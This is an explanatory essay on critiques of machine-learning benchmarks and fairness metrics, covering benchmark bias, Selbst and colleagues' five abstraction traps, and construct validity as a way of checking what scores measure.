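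Their two main examples are ImageNet, the image benchmark from the previous section, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. One of ImageNet's creators called it an "attempt to map the entire world of objects". About 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States, and roughly 1% each came from China and India. Raji and colleagues also cite work showing that a version built from Hindi search queries would look quite different, even for an everyday word like "spice". GLUE's makers asked colleagues informally for ideas, got about 30 proposals, and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing or an awkward format. The remaining tasks were all in English and barely tested negation or the way people use context to mean more than they literally say.

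A set of tasks chosen like this can still be useful. But in January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues argue that no finite collection of tasks, however large, can support such a conclusion.

The stronger objection is that a benchmark's tasks are not drawn from a defined population. Their finite number alone can't be the problem, since a pollster can learn a good deal about 50 million voters from 1,000 of them. That works because the pollster can say who the voters are and draw from them at random. Nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, so nobody can draw a random sample of it, and the tasks end up being whatever was convenient for a few research groups.

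This objection also does little to undermine rankings. Salaudeen and Hardt found that models ranked in the same order on ImageNet and on a dataset deliberately made unlike it, so a local and rather arbitrary test can still identify the better method. Raji and colleagues would keep using benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. Even then, someone must decide what score is good enough. They quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for a botanist sorting irises, but that a person about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99%.

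### What researchers value, and how far the criticism has spread

One would expect researchers to discuss elsewhere in their papers what benchmarks leave out. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) looked for such discussion in 100 of the most cited papers from the field's two most prestigious long-running conferences, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read more than 3,500 sentences from the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, and noted every quality presented as desirable.

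The study found 59 such values. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Sixty-eight percent did not mention any societal need that the work might meet, and only 4% rigorously tried to connect the work to such a need. One paper discussed possible harms, and another mentioned only that they might exist.

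The ranking of values is more reliable than the labels on any single paper, because pairs of readers agreed strongly on which values were most common overall but only moderately on which values a given paper contained. The sample is deliberately unusual, since Birhane and colleagues wanted the papers that other researchers most admired. A single paper on a faster training algorithm can reasonably leave out justice, just as a paper on steel can leave out prisons, but this defense is less convincing when it has to cover nearly all of the field's most cited papers.

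Birhane and colleagues also counted the papers' corporate ties. The share of papers with at least one corporate author rose from 24% in the earlier years to 55% in the later ones. If funding is included, 79% of the later papers had corporate ties, nearly as many as had university ties (81%). They conclude that researchers define values like performance in ways that concentrate power. The ties are documented, but the conclusion about power depends on how one reads the papers, and someone with different politics could accept all the counts without accepting that conclusion.

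By the mid-2020s many researchers were making this kind of criticism. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 written mainly to discuss problems with benchmarks. Almost 55% dated from 2023 or later. The critics worked in cybersecurity, linguistics, economics, sociology and philosophy as well as computer science. The review sorts their complaints into nine groups, including careless data collection and commercial incentives.

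One case in the review shows how a model can score highly by learning something useless. A model that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays very accurately had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, because most of the positive training images contained one. It was recognising patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed, but a hospital would want it to find the undiagnosed ones.

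The review is good evidence that the criticism is widespread and growing, but weaker evidence that it is correct. Eriksson and colleagues followed references and citations outward from Raji and colleagues' paper, keeping only work that mainly criticised benchmarks. Because the search selected for critics, it can't show what share of researchers agree with them.

### Who builds the tests and who can win

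Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to inform the accuracy and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act. If so, the people who design a widely used benchmark will have some influence over which products reach the market. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that this influence is already a form of oppression.

They take the word from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used it more broadly than most people do. For Young, a group is oppressed when ordinary institutions routinely hold back its members' ability to develop and express themselves, even if nobody intends it. She distinguished five "faces" of oppression, and Branford and Kraft find four of them in benchmarking:

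- **Exploitation:** some people do the work and others collect most of the benefit.
- **Marginalisation:** people cannot take part in useful activity, or can do so only at the edges.
- **Powerlessness:** people take part but have no say over the terms.
- **Cultural imperialism:** one group's outlook passes for the neutral standard, and other outlooks seem odd or partial.

Anyone may publish a benchmark, but only a few become standards, and other researchers then have to compete on terms they didn't set. Branford and Kraft call this powerlessness. They apply the same term to workers who label test data under a client's detailed instructions, and to members of the public, who see the scores but can't inspect how they were produced. Their example of cultural imperialism is RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark for offensive language that relies on a single automated scoring service. Many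 researchers who use it have adopted that service's contested definition of "toxic" without debating it.

Leading scores now require enormous computing power and a great deal of data and engineering. A small university group can publish an improvement, but a large company is much better placed to turn it into a product, which Branford and Kraft count as exploitation. Groups that can't afford to compete, or that work on languages the main benchmarks ignore, get less recognition. The largest companies can also bend the rules. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. OpenAI paid for the creation of the FrontierMath benchmark, and the public learned of this only when the company announced a model that did well on it.

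Branford and Kraft draw on the philosopher Maeve McKeown, who calls a structural injustice "avoidable" when powerful agents could change it but fail to. They think well-funded labs are such agents, though they do not accuse most researchers of bad faith.

### Whose knowledge the questions test

The best numerical support for the political argument comes from a study of benchmark questions. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) examined the papers behind 30 such benchmarks. They chose 20 for their citation counts and 10 because reports on leading models often used them. For 20 of the datasets, they also linked the people and places in the questions to Wikidata, a public database of facts, and counted genders, occupations, religions and locations.

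The benchmarks' content leans heavily toward the United States, Christianity, men and English. The United States accounts for 56% of the location names in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 31% in StrategyQA. Christianity or Catholicism is among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data to check. Benchmarks built from Wikipedia mention many more men than women. So does CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, where 179 questions contain words like "he" or "man" and only 49 contain words like "she" or "woman". Of the 30 benchmarks, 29 are in English only, and the other consists of translations of an English benchmark.

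Most of the benchmark papers give little information about the people who wrote and labelled the questions. Among the 29 benchmarks that used human annotators, 17 papers gave no demographic information about them, and none gave age, gender or ethnicity. Researchers at one American organisation, the Allen Institute for AI, co-wrote 13 of the 30 papers. Kraft and colleagues say that the missing information prevented them from testing statistically whether a narrow group of makers produced a narrow set of questions.

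Lopsided questions also don't necessarily lead to worse models. If a question asks what a woman did after washing clothes, changing "woman" to "man" barely alters the skill it tests. Counting who appears in the questions therefore doesn't show whom a model serves badly, which would require comparing its accuracy on questions about different groups and places. The worry is more serious with factual knowledge. A model can answer questions about Indonesian history badly and lose almost nothing on BoolQ, so a developer who wants a higher score has little reason to pay for Indonesian data. The previous section described a related effect that makes this plausible, in which choosing training documents to resemble one benchmark's questions produced a specialised model. Kraft and colleagues did not set out to show that any company had left data out for this reason.

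### How much of the political argument holds up

Counts show fairly reliably that a few institutions write many of the popular tests, that nearly all of those tests are in English, and that business has a growing part in influential research. The evidence is thin for Branford and Kraft's inference that benchmarks cause or entrench this inequality, because nobody has compared the field with one that did without benchmarks. Some of the limited historical evidence points the other way. In Liberman's account of speech research, shared tests opened the field to newcomers. If public scores disappeared, the largest companies would still own the most computers, and small labs would lose a cheap way to show that their methods work.

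Branford and Kraft anticipate part of this reply. They say that high costs seem inevitable only because the field defines progress narrowly, and that other kinds of progress would be cheaper to pursue. This is a good point about evaluation for neglected languages, which needs more attention as much as more computing power. It is less persuasive about abilities that have so far improved with scale.

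The word "oppression" also fits some of these groups much better than others. Young's account of powerlessness contrasted professionals, who exercise judgement at work, with people who merely follow orders. Poorly paid annotators with no control over their instructions fit the second description, but a researcher with a doctorate who resents having to beat a leaderboard fits it badly, and Branford and Kraft acknowledge that this case complicates Young's distinction. Whether the injustice is "avoidable" depends on what a powerful lab could change by itself. If a lab stopped publishing scores, it might simply lose customers to its rivals, but it could report results for each language, or say who wrote the tests it paid for, at very little cost.

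Their boldest claim is that many highly visible benchmarks "achieve nothing more than" misleading the public into thinking that AI is becoming more human-like and making the subject look too difficult for outsiders. There is evidence that scores can mislead. Eriksson and colleagues recount a 2023 test in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems posted online before September 5, 2021 but none of those posted later, which suggests that it had memorised the older answers. Branford and Kraft also cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, nearly half of which had no published evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure.

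Still, a lack of evidence that benchmarks are valid does not show that they are invalid, and "nothing more" is too strong. Scores on FrontierMath rose in the same period that AI began to settle well-known open problems. Zhang and colleagues found that different benchmarks largely agree on how models rank once all the models have had equal preparation. Eriksson and colleagues, who are among the critics, report a finding that scores on many safety benchmarks rise and fall with general ability, so a company could pass off a more capable model as a safer one. That is a serious flaw in a safety test, but it would be strange if the scores tracked nothing. Practice at taking tests may account for part of what the scores share, though it could hardly explain new mathematical proofs.

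Branford and Kraft advise scepticism about claims of near-human reasoning because the people who make these claims profit from them. That financial interest is a good reason to check the claims, and in mathematics people now can. In medicine the scores are harder to interpret. Eriksson and colleagues describe a study that compared clinical benchmarks with what medical practitioners said they wanted from AI. Most of the benchmarks did not match those needs, and there were none for the tasks that practitioners wanted most urgently.

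## The five abstraction traps of Selbst and colleagues

Fairness researchers designed their metrics to correct for what accuracy leaves out. Selbst and colleagues argued in 2019 that these metrics share a flaw with accuracy, because they still describe a model by its inputs and outputs and ignore the court or company that uses it. They wrote as members of the field and thought most of its papers excellent on their own terms, but they objected to the method those papers shared. They supported their argument with examples and did not measure how often researchers fall into each trap.

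### Fairness as a property of courts and employers

The central claim of Selbst and colleagues is that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as criminal justice and employment, not of the technical tools within them. On this view, calling a model fair when considered by itself is a category error, because it applies the word to the wrong kind of thing.

Suppose a formula adds ten points to the risk score of everyone in one ethnic group. Nobody can tell from the formula alone whether it wrongs anyone. It would be outrageous in a bail hearing, but in a screening programme for an inherited disease that is more common in that group, it could get people a blood test sooner.

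People will keep calling models unfair as shorthand for "likely to make a bail system unfair", which does little harm. It is more dangerous when a developer calls a model fair and a court takes this as a promise that its own decisions will be fair. Most of the paper's practical advice depends only on the weaker claim that a model's result on a fairness metric does not settle whether the system around it is fair.

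### The three frames

How much an evaluation leaves out depends on where the evaluator draws the boundary of the system. Selbst and colleagues describe three such boundaries, which they call frames.

| Frame | What the evaluator examines | A question about a pretrial risk tool |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The model, taking the data and recorded outcomes as given | How often does it correctly predict a missed hearing? |
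| Data | Also the choice of features, outcomes and groups | Does it wrongly flag one group more often than another? |
| Sociotechnical | Also the people and institutions that act on the output | Who goes to jail? |

An evaluator cannot define fairness in the algorithmic frame, because the only aim there is to capture the relationship between the data and the recorded outcomes. Fairness researchers moved to the data frame when they began to ask about demographic groups and bias in the training data. But the tool only produces a prediction, and the court decides whether to release people, set bail or detain them. Selbst and colleagues hold that people should judge the fairness of this decision, which is visible only in the sociotechnical frame.

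### The framing trap

An evaluator falls into the framing trap by failing to model the whole system over which a social criterion such as fairness is supposed to hold. The paper's example is a risk tool whose developer guarantees that a court using certain thresholds will keep racial disparity below some percentage. The guarantee assumes that judges follow the tool's recommendations, but a judge may ignore the score or depart from it more often for one group than for another.

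In a hypothetical example, a tool recommends release for 70% of each of two groups, so it satisfies demographic parity exactly. Judges overrule 5% of those recommendations in group A and 20% in group B, and they detain everyone the tool did not recommend for release. As a result, 66.5% of group A and 56% of group B are released.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at hearings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
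| Tool recommends release | 700 | 700 |
| Judges overrule the tool and detain | 35 | 140 |
| People released | 665 (66.5%) | 560 (56%) |

The gap is zero in the tool's output and 10.5 percentage points in the jail. More generally, a group's release rate is

r(1 − o) + (1 − r)u

where r is the share of people the tool recommends for release, o is the share of those people whom judges detain anyway, and u is the share of the tool's detention recommendations that judges turn into releases. The example sets u to zero. If judges had also released 35% of the people in group B whom the tool wanted to detain, and none in group A, the gap would have closed. So judges can create a disparity or remove one, and an evaluator who knows only r cannot tell which has happened.

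Selbst and colleagues look for a remedy in science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other. The sociologist John Law uses the term "heterogeneous engineering" for designing the human and technical parts of a system together. A mobile phone needs network companies, regulators and someone to call as well as batteries and wireless protocols, so a company that designed only the handset would not have a usable product. In the court example, the developer would have to treat the judges' decisions as part of the design by drawing the boundary to include o and u, but would not have to engineer the judges themselves.

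### The portability trap

The portability trap is the failure to see that a solution designed for one social setting may mislead or harm people in another. Programmers learn early to prize code that works anywhere. This habit suits machine learning, because once someone has described a problem as sorting cases into two classes, the same software can predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work. Selbst and colleagues found the same habit in fairness research. Some papers treat a definition of fairness as a module that developers can add to any task, and one describes a "fair wrapper" for any model.

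Such modules rely on assumptions. Some fairness methods assume that the recorded data are close to the facts that matter, and others that the groups are broadly alike in the relevant respect. Court attendance records may meet the first assumption, while arrest records from a heavily policed neighbourhood may not. Courts can differ enough that a tool suits one but not another. Computer scientists have methods for moving a model between settings, but these account only for changes in how often features and outcomes occur together. They can represent a county where more people miss court, but not one whose residents disagree with people in neighbouring counties about what justifies jail.

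Selbst and colleagues draw their remedy from the sociologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French electrical equipment in Africa. She held that designers write a "script" into an object, a set of expectations about who will use it and how, and that the script can fail when the object moves. In their retelling, French light bulbs and generators failed in West Africa because the engineers had considered different electrical sockets but not how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. Following Akrich, Selbst and colleagues ask developers to write down the intended uses and limits of their code.

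The original study, *Comment décrire les objets techniques?* (Akrich, 1987), describes a solar lighting kit that did shut its users out. The manufacturers' client was a French government agency, which had commissioned the kit for developing countries, partly to help the French solar industry. To stop anyone from damaging the kit, the manufacturers gave it sealed batteries and non-standard plugs. They also fixed the length of the wires, because longer ones would have wasted power, and left out a separate switch, so people had to reach up to the lamp to turn it on. Villagers could not buy the right fluorescent tubes outside the capital. The English version, a chapter in *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (Bijker and Law, 1992), adds that the contractor forbade villagers to call a local electrician and promised to visit twice a year instead.

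The generators did well. Officials gave them to village youth associations in rural Senegal, which used them for parties and plays, lent them to members and rented them to other villagers. Whoever borrowed one paid for the fuel. The fuel tank made this arrangement easy because it separated the cost of running the generator from the cost of buying it, which the government had paid.

The equipment designed specifically for developing countries served its users badly, while the generators, designed for "other men and other skies" in Akrich's phrase, worked well. Villagers could move them, share them and see what each hour of use cost. This weakens the paper's statement that designing for portability will "almost always" undo fairness. By analogy, a court's freedom to inspect and alter a risk tool may matter as much as the setting its developers built it for.

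### The formalism trap

The formalism trap is the failure to account for the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness, which no formula can settle. One problem is that people can't use mathematics alone to choose between conflicting fairness metrics, such as those in the dispute over COMPAS, a criminal risk score that passed one metric and failed another. The choice depends on what each mistake does to people. An employer who mistakenly interviews a weak candidate loses an hour, but a court that wrongly flags a defendant may keep that person in jail.

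Perhaps no formula describes fairness. Selbst and colleagues give three reasons: fairness is partly about procedure, it depends on context, and people dispute what it means.

Their example of procedure is the 80% rule, a guideline from the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) explains that the agency treats it as strong evidence of unlawful impact if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. Suppose an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants. The ratio is 70%, so the employer fails the test. The employer can still argue that its selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the applicants can answer that it refused an equally effective method that discriminates less. The employer may therefore win despite the 70% ratio. An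 employer with a ratio of 84% still breaks the law if it turns down one applicant because she is a woman.

In 2015, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues turned the opening 80% test into a mathematical measure of bias. Two of them, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, later co-wrote the paper on the traps, where they say it is incorrect to think of the law as the 80% threshold alone. Abebe and colleagues add that some employers now treat the guideline as a target and neglect other forms of discrimination. In the invented court above, group B's release rate is 84% of group A's, so the tool would meet the threshold even though judges overruled it four times as often for group B.

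Context matters because people draw distinctions all the time, and telling which ones are wrongful requires knowledge of the society. Fairness is also contestable, since communities argue about it and change their minds. A developer who hard-codes one definition takes a side in that argument without the public process that a change in the law would require.

The remedy is Pinch and Bijker's theory, presented in *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, of why technologies take the form they do. Early in a technology's life, different groups want it to solve different problems, and designers build competing versions. Eventually the groups stop arguing and one version becomes standard, a stage the theory calls closure. The best version doesn't necessarily win, since a powerful company may impose its own. People can also reach closure by redefining the problem so that an existing product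 solves it. For example, they may replace the question "Can we make hiring fair?" with "Can we get the ratio above 80%?", which the software can do.

Selbst and colleagues think researchers can still use formulas, but should ask which group's problem a formula solves and keep the debate open until it has addressed the concerns of more groups. They worry that companies selling risk tools want the debate settled, while the people who receive the scores have little say.

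### The ripple effect trap

Even a developer who has modelled the judges may get their behaviour wrong, because the tool itself may change it. The ripple effect trap is the failure to understand how a new technology alters the behaviour and values of the system it enters. Before a court has a risk tool, a probation officer typically makes a recommendation from personal observation and the judge forms a view. With the tool, the judge sees a calculated score first. Some judges may defer to the score because it looks rigorous, and others may resent a private company's influence on their work. Both reactions may fade or harden as the scores become familiar, so the rates of 5% and 20% in the invented example could be quite different a year later.

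A risk score can also shift the values that guide sentencing. A judge has at least seven traditional aims to weigh, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. The score puts a number on only one of them, keeping dangerous people away from others. Selbst and colleagues worry that judges will therefore give that aim the most weight.

Some such changes can be anticipated because researchers have documented common ones. The computer scientist Rob Kling used the term "reinforcement politics" for the way existing groups use a new technology to strengthen their position. The paper's example is Steve Barley's study of CT scanners, machines that build up images of the inside of the body, in two similar hospitals. The scanners became a resource in an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians over who could run the machine and interpret its pictures. Hunter (2010), who re-analyses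 Barley's study in *Same technology, different outcome?*, summarises its finding as very different organisational outcomes from the same technology in similarly composed departments.

Another common change is reactivity, in which people alter their behaviour because someone is measuring it. COMPAS relied partly on a questionnaire with a question about how many of the defendant's friends had been arrested. Defendants can easily guess which answer looks bad, and if they start to lie, a model trained on honest answers will make less accurate predictions about them.

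A government can also use a tool for a new purpose. A county might adopt a risk score to release more people, then elect officials who use the same score to detain more. Selbst and colleagues recommend asking such "what if" questions during design and running pilot studies to see whether judges follow the score's recommendations. But in Barley's hospitals, two similar departments reorganised themselves differently around the same type of machine, so a pilot in one courthouse may be a poor guide to another.

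### The solutionism trap

The solutionism trap is the failure to recognise that the best answer to a problem may not involve technology. Selbst and colleagues say that fairness research, which grew out of computer science, has no concept of a system without a technical intervention. A careful developer might start with a model and do a good job of widening the analysis to include the judges, then the lawyers and the local politics, without ever asking whether to build the model.

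Selbst and colleagues describe two situations in which more modelling will not help. In the first, people are still arguing over what fairness requires, so a model must use a single definition even though the definition will keep changing. In the second, the relevant facts are too numerous or too hard to measure, as when the outcome depends on how local politics will change. A rough approximation is then as likely to make things worse as better.

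A technical fix can also distract from a more useful reform. Abebe and colleagues give the example of software that equalises college admission offers between groups, which a government might adopt as a cheaper substitute for improving high schools in poor neighbourhoods.

The remedy is for developers to be willing to put the project aside, as some researchers in human-computer interaction already advocate, and to publish what they learned from the investigation. This is sensible but hard for them to do. A company with a contract to supply a risk tool has an obvious reason to conclude that the county needs one, so the county would do better to decide whether it does before inviting bids.

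### Checking a pretrial tool in reverse order

Selbst and colleagues suggest that developers consider the traps in the reverse of the paper's order, so that they ask whether to build a tool before asking how. For a pretrial risk tool, the check works as follows.

1. **Solutionism:** Does a risk tool suit the goal of reducing pretrial detention? Researchers should compare it with the existing human process, and with policies that would make it unnecessary, such as releasing people charged with nonviolent crimes by default.
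2. **Ripple effect:** Will the tool change the court so much that it no longer solves the original problem? A prediction of dangerousness may draw attention away from rehabilitation, for example.
3. **Formalism:** Does the design leave room for procedure and disagreement? The developer could use a model that people can interpret, and the court could give defence lawyers a formal chance to challenge the result.
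4. **Portability:** Do the assumptions in the code match this court? Developers should expect to modify any off-the-shelf method, even one with "fair" in its name.
5. **Framing:** Does the fairness requirement apply to the score or to the decision to detain? Does the outcome in the data match the one the tool is supposed to predict?

A developer may stop and consider a technical solution at any stage, but only after answering the questions raised by all five traps and publishing the answers as limitations. The law sometimes settles whether to build a tool. Pennsylvania, for example, requires a risk assessment tool for sentencing, but the checks for the other four traps still apply there.

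The order is the most useful part of the advice, because a team that has already spent a year on a model will rarely abandon it. However, the paper doesn't say how much evidence of a ripple effect should stop a project, so a determined developer could answer every question briefly and carry on.

### Which traps catch accuracy benchmarks

Selbst and colleagues wrote about fairness research, and their central claim does not apply to accuracy. Accuracy is a property of a model on a dataset, so saying that a model got 94% of 2,000 old messages right is not a category error. The traps matter when a buyer takes the 94% to mean that the model will work in a particular office, but not when someone only wants to know which of two training methods is better.

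The framing trap applies with little change. A hospital's alarm may detect an infection correctly but do no good because nurses have learned to ignore alarms. The drop in accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet was a mild case of the portability trap, and housing tenants learning to write "flood" would be a ripple effect. The solutionism trap applies because a leaderboard compares models only with one another, not with alternatives such as hiring another nurse.

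Whether the formalism trap applies depends on the label. People seldom argue about whether a handwritten digit is a seven, so a formula that counts correct sevens loses very little. But they often disagree about which comments are toxic, and the designers of a benchmark for toxic language have to pick an answer. Johnson extends this worry to generative AI, arguing that benchmarks construct a capability by how they define the task, which lets designers fix one worldview as if it were universal. Part of the evidence is that changing a minor word in a question can sharply change a model's answers, so a score may partly measure sensitivity to wording. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) makes a similar argument about theories of intelligence. It proposes that researchers work out what a claimed ability would require, and how it might fail, before they build the benchmark. This is close to the reverse-order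 check, which also addresses meaning before measurement.

### Extensions to AI safety and public procurement

Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, applied the five traps beyond fairness. They compared three research fields by the main danger each addresses: extinction in AI safety, inequality in fair machine learning, and accidents in what they call human-in-the-loop autonomy, which covers robots, self-driving cars and other machines that work around people. Each field had widened the frame of its parent discipline, but in their view not enough.

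The clearest case Andrus and colleagues give is self-driving cars. Engineers know that these cars will affect traffic and road design, so they add those effects to their models as further variables. Andrus and colleagues object that this assumes self-driving cars will dominate, when a city might prefer another form of transport. They see a similar narrowness in AI safety, where researchers studying how to match a system's objective to human wishes borrowed game theory and its assumption of perfectly rational agents. They suggest, as an example of the formalism trap, that people's trust in a machine may depend more on whether they can predict it than on a mathematical proof that it is safe.

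Selbst and colleagues restate the reverse-order check as five general questions, but they doubt that avoiding the traps is enough, since knowing about a trap doesn't teach anyone how a courtroom works. They would train graduate students in something like a legal or medical clinic, with real clients and long consultations. Their comparison of fields is suggestive, but they did not test the clinics, and they described AI safety when it had no independent conference.

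In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology shift the critique from computer scientists to the officials who order software. They define a misabstraction as a description that omits critical context and so causes problems when people use the resulting system. They also divide the sociotechnical frame into three layers: operational (the people who use the tool), organisational (management and procedures) and institutional (laws and norms).

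Their case is a request for bids from the Dutch public employment service, which wanted a system to match jobseekers with vacancies. They examined six documents that set out the requirements and found an omission at every level.

| Level | What the documents left out | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Any measure of acceptable performance, overall or by group | The system works worse for some jobseekers and nobody notices |
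| Operational | A clear way for caseworkers to see why the system made a match | Caseworkers cannot spot or report bad patterns |
| Organisational | A complaints route for jobseekers | Problems go unreported |
| Institutional | Non-discrimination law | The supplier has no contractual duty to check for bias |

The omissions make each other worse. If caseworkers can't interpret the matches, they send little feedback, and the developers may take the silence as a sign that the system works. The same documents covered privacy and security in detail, so the officials could write social requirements when they thought of them.

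The employment service had not yet built the system, so the study can show that safeguards were missing but not that anyone was harmed. De Troya and colleagues acknowledge that the service may already have a complaints procedure, and Dutch discrimination law applies whether or not a tender mentions it. Still, the case makes the framing trap easier to act on, because an official can add an accuracy threshold and a complaints route to a contract far more easily than a programmer can model a judge.

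### All models leave something out

The critics accept that every model abstracts and do not argue against modelling itself. Selbst and colleagues call abstractions essential to computer science and say that including everyone and everything that interacts with a tool would destroy the benefit of abstracting. They ask for a boundary that includes at least one technical element and one social element, with a statement of what lies outside it. Andrus and colleagues say that technical work will always rely on abstraction. De Troya and colleagues add that organisations rely on it too, since a caseworker and a data scientist could not cooperate if each had to know everything the other knows.

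Bijker and Law describe a model as a bet that, for certain purposes, some things matter more than others. Selbst and colleagues claim that fairness researchers habitually make a bad bet by assuming that the machine learning model matters more than the institution.

The critics have no rule for when to stop adding context. Akrich pointed out in 1987 that someone describing everything connected to a car would start with nuts and bolts and end up at the electoral system, with no reason to stop except fatigue. The Delft definition has a related weakness. Under it, a description is flawed if it leaves out "critical" context, but people often learn what was critical only after something has gone wrong.

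A partial answer is to ask whether the missing fact could change the decision. In the invented court, the rate at which judges overrule the tool turns equal treatment into a gap of 10.5 points, so a claim about equal release rates has to include it. The colour of the courtroom walls almost certainly does not matter. This test won't find factors that nobody has thought of, but it requires anyone who promises a fair outcome to name the human decisions the promise depends on.

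### Human decisions are biased too

A stronger practical objection is that courts and employers were unfair long before they used software. Selbst and colleagues agree that decisions by probation officers and judges are full of potential for bias, and their check requires a comparison with the existing human process. But they spend most of the paper on what can go wrong with a tool, and a reader could easily forget that rejecting it leaves the old system in place.

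Abebe and colleagues, who accept much of the critique, argue more directly for formulas. Officials often work to vague standards, such as "the best interests of the child" or "the most qualified applicant". Vagueness lets them consider unusual circumstances, but it also hides important choices from scrutiny and leaves more room for individual bias. A programmer can't leave the standard vague, so someone has to decide what counts as high risk or good performance, and the public can then object to that decision.

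At a bail hearing, for example, the legal question is whether a defendant will flee or violently harm someone. Some pretrial tools instead predict any missed appearance, including one by a person who had no bus fare or mixed up the date. Abebe and colleagues criticise such tools for exaggerating the danger that defendants pose. Critics can make this objection because the tool has a written definition of failure. A judge can confuse forgetfulness with flight without leaving any record for them to examine.

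Some of the traps also apply to human institutions. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) argues that the guarantees of technical methods depend on unrealistic assumptions, but it also finds that many of the limits it identifies are limits of fairness as an ethical value. Judges disagree about what fairness requires even when they use no software. But software adds scale and rigidity, because a single choice by a developer can govern thousands of hearings until someone rewrites the code.

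The objection therefore doesn't defeat the critique, but it means a county should ask whether the court is fairer with the tool, rather than whether the tool is fair. Suppose that before the invented tool arrived, judges released 60% of group A and 45% of group B, a gap of 15 points. With the tool, the gap is 10.5 points and judges release more people from both groups. The developer's promise of equal treatment is false, but the court has still improved by this measure. If judges had previously released 60% and 55%, the same tool would have more than doubled the gap. The tool's fairness score is the same in both cases, so a county can tell them apart only if it kept records of whom its judges released before the tool arrived.

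## The case for keeping numbers but validating what they measure

Some researchers think better numbers are the right answer to most of the critics' complaints. In their view, evaluators go wrong by measuring carelessly, as when they treat arrest counts as a measure of crime or multiple-choice scores as a measure of understanding. Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring concepts that are hard to define, such as democracy and political ideology, and they have methods for checking whether a number measures what people think it does.

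### How psychologists test a test

Many of these methods come from psychology. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the committee's main new idea, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

Some tests are fairly easy to check. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle only wants to know whether the score predicts good work, and can find out by waiting to see how they do on the job. A test of anxiety is harder to check because nobody can observe anxiety directly and compare it with the score. Cronbach and Meehl called such an attribute a construct, meaning something psychologists suppose people have and expect to affect test performance.

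In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship.) Suppose the test's maker says it measures proneness to anxiety. A sceptic could reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

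The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the test measures anxiety, its scores should correlate with how tense a student seems to his fraternity brothers and with his scores on an established anxiety scale. In the example they do, at 0.45 and 0.68. If the test measures ambition, its scores should also correlate with the student's career aims, and they don't. No single result proves the test's maker right, but together they make the ambition explanation hard to believe.

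Validating a measure doesn't require a perfect standard at the start. People first trusted thermometers because the mercury roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. They later trusted the mercury more than their skin because it gave more regular results, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. Researchers who want to measure "reasoning" in a language model also lack a perfect standard, but they may still be able to make progress, as people did with thermometers.

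### Fairness as a measurement problem

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these ideas to fairness research in *Measurement and Fairness*. They argue that many of the harms fairness researchers study come from a mismatch between a construct and the number used to measure it.

They would first check whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience got 6 out of 100 from a model of teacher effectiveness, then 96 the following year. Since a teacher is very unlikely to change that much, the model was probably measuring something else. Jacobs and Wallach then list seven kinds of evidence about construct validity:

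- **Face validity:** Do the scores look plausible?
- **Content validity:** Does the measure cover everything relevant to the construct, and nothing else?
- **Convergent validity:** Does it agree with trusted measures of the same construct?
- **Discriminant validity:** Does it differ from measures of other constructs?
- **Predictive validity:** Does it predict related facts that did not go into it?
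- **Hypothesis validity:** Does it support what researchers already know about the construct?
- **Consequential validity:** What happens when people use it?

The criminal risk score COMPAS has a problem with content validity. Its developer defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest. COMPAS scores would probably agree closely with those from another tool built on arrests, but this would be false reassurance because both tools rely on the same flawed measure of reoffending.

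Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness itself as a construct whose meaning people dispute. In the argument over COMPAS, one side wanted equal error rates and the other wanted equal predictive value. Jacobs and Wallach say that these formulas measure different ideas of fairness, so the argument was about values, and that conducting it in mathematics shut out the people the scores affected. They therefore accept much of the formalism trap critique, but their analysis also gives people a reason to keep both formulas and state which idea each one measures.

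### When spending stands in for need

Disaggregated evaluation became well known through *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems for guessing a person's gender from a photograph had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women. But comparing groups works only if the recorded answers measure the right thing. In a famous case from American health care, the comparison between groups looked fine even though the recorded answers measured the wrong thing.

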